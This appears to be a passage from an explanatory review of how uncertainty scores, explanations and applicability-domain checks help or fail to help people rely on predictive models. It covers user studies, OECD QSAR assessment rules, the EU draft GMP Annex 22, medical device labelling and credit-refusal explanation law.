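*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* includes a study in which five medical experts judged a model's classifications of nine blood cells. Three were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts saw the image, the prediction and an uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed. They then saw which parts of the image made the model uncertain, and said whether this changed their confidence.

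The experts agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong predictions. The paper treats this as evidence that an uncertainty score isn't enough to prevent over-reliance. But in half of those 30 responses, the score was misleadingly low. The study also had no group without scores, so the scores may still have reduced mistakes. The responses came from only five people, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, 12 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

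The explanations of uncertainty tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. Confidence in these predictions rose in four responses, each time because the explanation matched the expert's own doubts about the image. The experts apparently took this agreement as a sign that the model was competent.

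Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), asked whether describing a model's limits in advance helps lay users judge it. In their preregistered experiment, 418 participants in the UK each saw 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident examples and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal.

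Participants rated their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged about 73 in the group that had learned about the model's limits and 67 in the group without examples, perhaps because openness about a weakness made the system seem honest or carefully tested. The groups did not differ consistently in how closely their trust matched the model's performance, and the match did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants also barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and expecting it to be accurate, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between the three ratings.

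The set of 15 predictions a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and actual performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings. Even if everyone gave roughly the same ratings regardless of quality, the gap would still vary with the model's performance on each set, so the 31% need not be a sign that people noticed differences in quality, which is how Ventura and colleagues interpret it.

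This experiment also used something close to a domain warning. Each prediction came with a reliability score, based on how closely the network's internal response to the image matched its response to similar training images. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11. A careful user should discount such a prediction, but the experiment measured ratings instead of diagnoses, so it didn't test whether participants did. Every participant also saw the reliability scores, so the effect of the scores couldn't be measured against a comparison group.

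*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes warnings about a single output from descriptions of the kinds of cases where a model fails. A domain warning combines the two, since it applies to one prediction and gives the kind of input as the reason. Studies of general disclaimers or confidence scores are therefore only indirect evidence about domain warnings. A direct test would give two groups the same predictions, some on inputs outside the domain, and show the domain warnings to only one group.

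Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, compared ways of presenting the uncertainty of models that recognize handwritten digits. Of their 196 participants, 96 saw only accuracy figures. The other 100 also saw a map of which images a model was certain or uncertain about, with examples. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. Given two models with the same stated accuracy, the group with the map put more trust in the one with fewer uncertain images. The map may have revealed a real difference in robustness, or people may just prefer a model that appears more certain. Participants chose between whole models, not whether to accept single predictions, so the study can't show whether the map helps people decide which predictions to rely on.

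### Why the information fails to help

One possible reason is that people read an explanation as an argument for the answer, and a wrong answer can have a convincing argument too. For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote a short justification in the same style for every answer option, including the wrong ones. Participants who read a justification for a wrong answer had a new reason to believe it. This doesn't happen in every setting. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), a model's advice slightly raised people's confidence in their decisions, but adding an explanation did not raise it further.

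Probabilities and intervals are also easy to misread. A user may take the 90% for a conformal interval as the chance that it contains the true value in this particular case, although it is an average over all cases. A user may also mistake a narrow interval for evidence that the model is reliable for that kind of case. Zhang and colleagues stated confidence as a number out of ten because earlier work had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, but they did not compare the two formats.

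People also stop responding to warnings after many false alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In the earlier example of a domain check, about three warnings in four were false. If users ignored half of the warnings at random, the check would stop 15 of the 50 bad predictions instead of 30. When errors are rare, an even larger share of warnings is false. If only 5 of 1,000 predictions were bad and the check kept the same error rates, it would catch three of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

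The absence of a warning can also mislead. Research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, includes cases where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Chemical D is an example, since it passes every check but its prediction is still wrong. A chemist who would have noticed D's extra group without the model might not look for it after seeing that D passed.

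### Changes to the display and their costs

One remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance and could improve joint performance. But people then have to work through every case, so the model saves much less time than intended. Answering first also isn't always enough. In the income experiment, all the workers answered first and had to wait ten seconds before submitting, yet confidence scores still didn't improve their accuracy.

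Another option is to show evidence against the prediction. In a pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting words for both classes caused less over-reliance than highlighting words for the predicted class alone, but was less helpful when the model was right. They then tested a display that highlighted words for both classes only when the model's confidence was below its median, about 89%. People agreed with the uncertain predictions less often, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve because doubting the model's answer didn't give them a better one.

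More detail can also confuse people. Newen and colleagues found that the most confusing part of their uncertainty map was the coloured background, which showed estimates for images the model had not seen. They recommend showing the minimum that conveys the point. For a prediction interval, that might be the range, the decision threshold and a sentence such as "about 9 in 10 measured values fall inside ranges like this". A domain warning could name the feature or structural group that makes the input unusual, giving an expert something to check. Both designs are reasonable, but a developer would still have to test them on users.

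A check with fewer false alarms can stop more bad predictions, even if it flags fewer of them. Suppose the domain check in the earlier example used a stricter standard for issuing warnings, so that it flagged 50 predictions instead of 125 and caught 20 of the 50 bad ones instead of 30. If users acted on all 50 warnings, they would stop 20 bad predictions, compared with 15 when they ignored half of the 125. The better cut-off therefore depends on how often users act on warnings, which the developer can measure by recording their response to each one.

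## What regulators require and what is done in practice

Rules on predictive models differ between fields partly because different people rely on the predictions. A chemicals regulator may have to judge a substance that nobody has tested, so it needs to know whether the model applies to that substance. A drug manufacturer runs the same model on thousands of similar items a day and can test it thoroughly beforehand. Medical device rules mainly determine what a manufacturer must tell clinicians, and lending rules determine what a lender must tell someone it has turned down.

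| Field | Tool required | Stage of use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Domain check, within a wider review of reliability | Each prediction under review | No agreed cut-offs |
| Drug manufacturing (EU draft) | All three, in some form | Mostly testing | No domain check on each input |
| Medical devices | Stated limits of use and average performance | Before sale, in the instructions | No required measure of uncertainty for each patient |
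| Lending | Reasons for the decision | After a refusal | Reasons don't show that the prediction was right |

### Chemicals: a checklist for each prediction

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company may submit a QSAR result instead of a laboratory test if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within the model's applicability domain, the result is adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and the company documents the method.

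The OECD's 2004 principles help with the first condition because they concern the model as a whole. But a valid model does not guarantee that each of its results is valid, as the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2023) said in a webinar. ECHA, which checks companies' submissions under REACH, therefore joined Italy's national health institute in leading a group of more than 40 experts to write principles for single predictions. The result was the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), which turns conditions much like those in REACH into checklists.

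The assessor starts with the model checklist, which follows the five principles of 2004, and checks, for example, whether the developer has described the source of the data and kept the test set separate from the training set. The developer may define the domain by any valid method, but the definition has to be precise enough for someone else to tell whether a substance is inside it. The developer should also measure the model's accuracy within that domain. Accuracy is usually higher when the domain is narrower.

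The prediction checklist has 14 elements, grouped under four principles:

1. The input must be correct. The structure has to represent the substance, and any other property that the model needs has to come from a reliable source.
2. The substance must be within the model's applicability domain, and none of the developer's stated limitations may apply to it.
3. The prediction must be reliable. The assessor tries to reproduce it, then considers the model's accuracy overall and on similar substances, whether the training set covers the substance's properties and structural fragments, whether the result fits the known mechanism, and whether other evidence agrees.
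4. The outcome must be fit for the regulatory purpose. The model has to predict the property that the regulation concerns, and the prediction has to allow a decision.

An accurate prediction can fail the fourth principle. An assessor who needs a chemical's ultimate half-life, which describes how fast it breaks down completely, can't use a model trained on primary half-lives, which describe how fast the original compound disappears. The principle also includes decidability, in much the same sense as Hanser's. If the legal limit for solubility in water is 0.10 mg/L and a model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty, the assessor can't tell from the prediction which side of the limit the substance is on.

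In the soil example, D passes a domain check on the model's two features. Under the third principle, the assessor also asks about structural fragments, similar substances and mechanism. Any of these questions could reveal the error in D, but only if someone has the necessary information from outside the model.

The assessor should normally discard a prediction for a substance outside the model's applicability domain, but may keep it with a valid justification, for instance if a laboratory test is technically impossible. A domain can also become out of date. If new measurements show that the model predicts similar substances well, the prediction becomes more credible even though the substance is still formally outside the domain.

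The framework does not require a prediction interval. It suggests estimating the error on a new substance by starting from the model's overall error and adjusting for the other elements. Each authority decides how much confidence it needs and how a company should demonstrate it.

The assessor rates the uncertainty of each element as low, medium or high. An element counts as high if the prediction fails it or the company hasn't documented it, unless there is a good justification. Some elements carry more weight, and an acceptable prediction should normally meet all of these with low or medium uncertainty. Two careful assessors could reach different verdicts on the same prediction because the framework gives no numerical cut-offs and no guidance on measuring accuracy on new chemicals. Scientists have not agreed on either, and the right cut-offs depend on the property and the purpose.

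Companies often combine several predictions. International guidelines on mutagenic impurities in medicines require two models, one based on expert rules and the other on statistics. If each model misses 20% of mutagenic substances, both miss only 4% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they make the same errors. For this reason, the OECD treats agreement between models as reducing uncertainty only if the models are independent and have different weaknesses. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, from 2024, adds a standard format for reporting such combined results.

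### How many models have a stated domain

*A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (Evangelista and Papa, 2025) covers 86 models that predict whether chemicals interfere with the thyroid hormone system. The models came from 30 papers published between 2010 and 2024.

| Practice | Models, of 86 |
|---|---|
| Tested on chemicals not used in training | 83 |
| Interpreted the mechanism or measured feature importance | 56 |
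| Defined an applicability domain explicitly | 54 |

The other 32 models, about 37%, had no explicit domain, which Evangelista and Papa call alarming. More than 70% of the 86 models appeared from 2021 onwards, long after the OECD agreed its principles, so habits from before the principles don't explain the gap.

The 37% somewhat overstates the problem. Four of the 32 models cover a single small family of industrial chemicals, so their limits are fairly obvious. For nine more, the developers compared their training data with collections of pesticides, cosmetics and drugs after building the models. The remaining 19 models, 22% of the full set, have neither obvious limits nor a comparison of this kind.

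A stated domain isn't always a measure of similarity to the training set. Leverage was the most common method, used for about 44% of models, but two papers defined the domain at least partly by the model's predicted probability.

These figures cover only the research models that each journal paper presented as its best. They don't show how often companies send regulators predictions without a domain check. Some software checks the domain automatically. VEGA, for example, gives a domain index with its predictions. The OECD encourages developers to add such functions, provided that an assessor can verify the result independently.

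### Drug manufacturing: the draft Annex 22

EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) set out how companies should make medicines. In July 2025, European regulators and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on artificial intelligence. PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that decides whether to reject a vial. It includes a version of each of the three tools:

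- **Domain.** Before testing, an expert in the process describes the inputs the model should handle, including rare variations. The annex calls this the input sample space. Where relevant, the expert divides it into subgroups, for instance by site, equipment or type of defect. Once the model is in use, the manufacturer regularly checks whether the inputs still fall within this space.
- **Attribution.** During testing, the system records which features contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Someone reviews those features before the manufacturer approves the test results.
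- **Confidence.** During testing, the system logs a confidence score for each prediction where applicable. The model should also have a threshold, and the manufacturer should consider whether to label cases with very low scores "undecided".

Most of these duties therefore apply to testing, and only the threshold can affect how a single item is handled in production. This is sensible for attribution, because its best-documented use is to expose accidental patterns, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, and a reviewer can find these in test results before they do any harm.

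It makes less sense for the domain check. Suppose a line inspects 100,000 vials a day and ten of them come from a new glass supplier. Those ten would hardly change any daily average, so a manufacturer could monitor the inputs as the draft specifies and still miss them. The confidence threshold may miss them too, because the draft doesn't require scores to match observed accuracy, and a classifier can give a high score to an input unlike any in its training data.

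The draft also says that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and that the test data should be sufficient for each subgroup. This can require a lot of data. Suppose human inspectors catch 95% of cracked vials. To show with 95% confidence that a model does better, a manufacturer needs at least 59 cracked vials, and with only 59 the model has to catch every one. Even a model that catches 98% in the long run would pass this test only 30% of the time, so a realistic test needs many more cracked vials.

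The draft annex applies only to models that always give the same output for the same input. Under it, manufacturers should not use generative AI, including large language models, for critical tasks. A classifier that reports a probability is still allowed if it gives the same probability each time for the same input. LIME and the general form of SHAP use random samples, so their explanations may not meet the standard that the draft sets for the model. Fixing the random seed would make the explanations repeatable.

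The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported that the draft was under revision and a final version was expected by the end of the year. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* workshop notice, many respondents supported allowing generative AI in some form, and the agency invited experts to a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to discuss possible safeguards. EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would decide whether to base the rules on a model's impact on the product instead of its type.

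Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Until a final version takes effect, manufacturers have only general rules on computerised systems, which were last substantially updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

### Human review and a classifier at the wrong site

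Under the draft, a manufacturer can test a model less if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then document that person's responsibility and monitor how consistently they perform, as it would for any manual process.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on human review. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes an April 2026 warning letter to a company that had used AI to write product specifications and production records. The FDA told the company that an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. The article adds that the FDA has not made clear how much review is enough.

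Checking outputs one at a time can miss a serious error. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The tool proposed a risk level based on a description of the incident and the answers to a few questions. The quality team then approved each classification.

During a periodic review, Bhandari and the company compared the tool's classifications by site and found that it had rated every deviation at one site medium or low risk. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave deviations a low or medium rating when their descriptions lacked words familiar from its training, such as "sterile". Some of them should have been rated high risk. The quality team hadn't noticed because each classification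 looked plausible on its own.

A simple domain check, in this case whether the training set included the site, would have revealed the problem before anyone used the tool there. The company has since introduced such a check, and using the tool at a new site now requires a formal change request and an assessment.

Attribution might not have helped, because LIME can't assign a weight to a word that isn't in the text. A reviewer would have seen which words in the packaging report affected the rating, but not that the tool relied on the word "sterile".

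Bhandari doesn't name the company or say how many deviations the tool misclassified, so the case shows how such a failure can happen but not how common it is.

### Medical devices: limits in the instructions

EU medical device law requires instructions for use to state a device's intended purpose, performance and contraindications. For devices that count as high-risk AI systems, the AI Act will also require manufacturers to state the accuracy that users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, manufacturers will also have to describe the required input data and how well the system performs for particular groups. The system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits and override its output, and help them stay aware of automation bias.

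These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but amendments published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. Reed Smith notes that the amendments removed machinery from most of these rules but left medical devices in.

In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that labels for AI-enabled devices describe known limitations, such as having few training cases of a rare form of a disease. A separate law from 2016 exempts some software from device regulation if it supports a clinician's decision and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The study of clinicians advised by a biased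 model casts doubt on this, because explanations did not prevent the drop in their accuracy.

These rules concern the device as a whole. A doctor can read on the label that the training set included few patients over 80, but has to remember this when an 85-year-old arrives. The rules don't require the software to check each patient against its training data or to give a prediction interval with each result.

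Some devices do check each input. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how 11 clinics in Thailand used the company's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system rejected photographs that were not clear enough to grade. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs, partly because many clinics had no room that nurses could darken. Patients whose photographs were rejected might have to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. The study shows how much inconvenience abstention can cause when conditions in use are worse than those in development. It did not measure how many wrong grades the check prevented.

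### Lending: reasons owed to the applicant

Credit law required lenders to give reasons for refusals long before modern attribution methods existed. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered. This requirement favours interventional SHAP, because observational SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to a feature that the model doesn't use.

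The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The choice is the same as the choice of baseline in SHAP, and it can change the answer. Suppose an applicant scores 70 points in total and the pass mark is 85:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
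|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 50 | 38 |
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 52 |

Either income or payment history can accurately be called the main reason for this refusal, depending on the comparison group. The applicant loses 20 points on income and 15 on payment history compared with all applicants, which makes income the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, the losses are 8 points on income and 12 on payment history, so the main reason is payment history.

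The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and lets those people contest them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Mike (2026) concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for people to contest these decisions, but not sufficient without other safeguards, including genuine human oversight.

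A second ruling, from February 2025, described what an explanation should contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation. It suggested that the company could instead say how much the result would have changed if the customer's personal data had been different. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that SHAP values can't reliably provide this information, but the credit bureau can get it by changing the data and running the model again.

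The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The covered systems include credit scoring but not medical devices as such, so a patient generally has no right under this article to an explanation of a diagnosis. AlgoSoc notes that the article applies only where the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

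It is unclear whether applicants can use the new right yet. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying systems such as credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that its system isn't legally high-risk.

The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a different purpose from showing that a prediction is right. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, and its model gives an applicant a risk of 12%, mainly because of high debt. If the lender reports this reason, the applicant knows what the model did but not how often it is wrong about similar borrowers. To judge whether to trust the prediction,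 the applicant would need that error rate and some assurance that the training set included such borrowers. The rules on giving reasons don't require the lender to supply either.

The explanation can still lead to a correction. If the applicant's credit file includes someone else's loan, the applicant can use a letter that mentions high debt to work out where to look. The applicant may be better placed than the lender to check the accuracy of the input, which is the first item on the OECD's list for chemicals.

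A lender can't easily measure how many of its refusals are mistakes. It learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so the data behind its prediction intervals and domain cut-offs leave out most of the people it would refuse. To find the error rate among refused applicants, it would have to lend to a random sample of them and accept the losses.

### Evidence that the requirements help

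Neither the OECD's framework nor the draft Annex 22 cites any measurement of how many wrong decisions its checks prevent. In the deployments in Thailand and at the drug company, a tool or the lack of one affected real work, but neither deployment included a comparison group. Lenders routinely give reasons in refusal letters, and the useful figure would be how often those reasons lead an applicant to find an error that changes the decision.

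A chemicals regulator could test its checklist for accepting predictions on substances that have both a prediction and a later laboratory result. Assessors who hadn't seen the results would apply the checklist, and the regulator would compare the error rates of the predictions they accepted and rejected. If 5% of the accepted predictions and 15% of the rejected ones were wrong, about 140 substances in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If two assessors judged each substance, the regulator could also measure how often they disagree.

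Most existing laboratory results would come from substances whose predictions the regulator had rejected, so the regulator would also have to commission tests on a random sample of substances whose predictions it had accepted.
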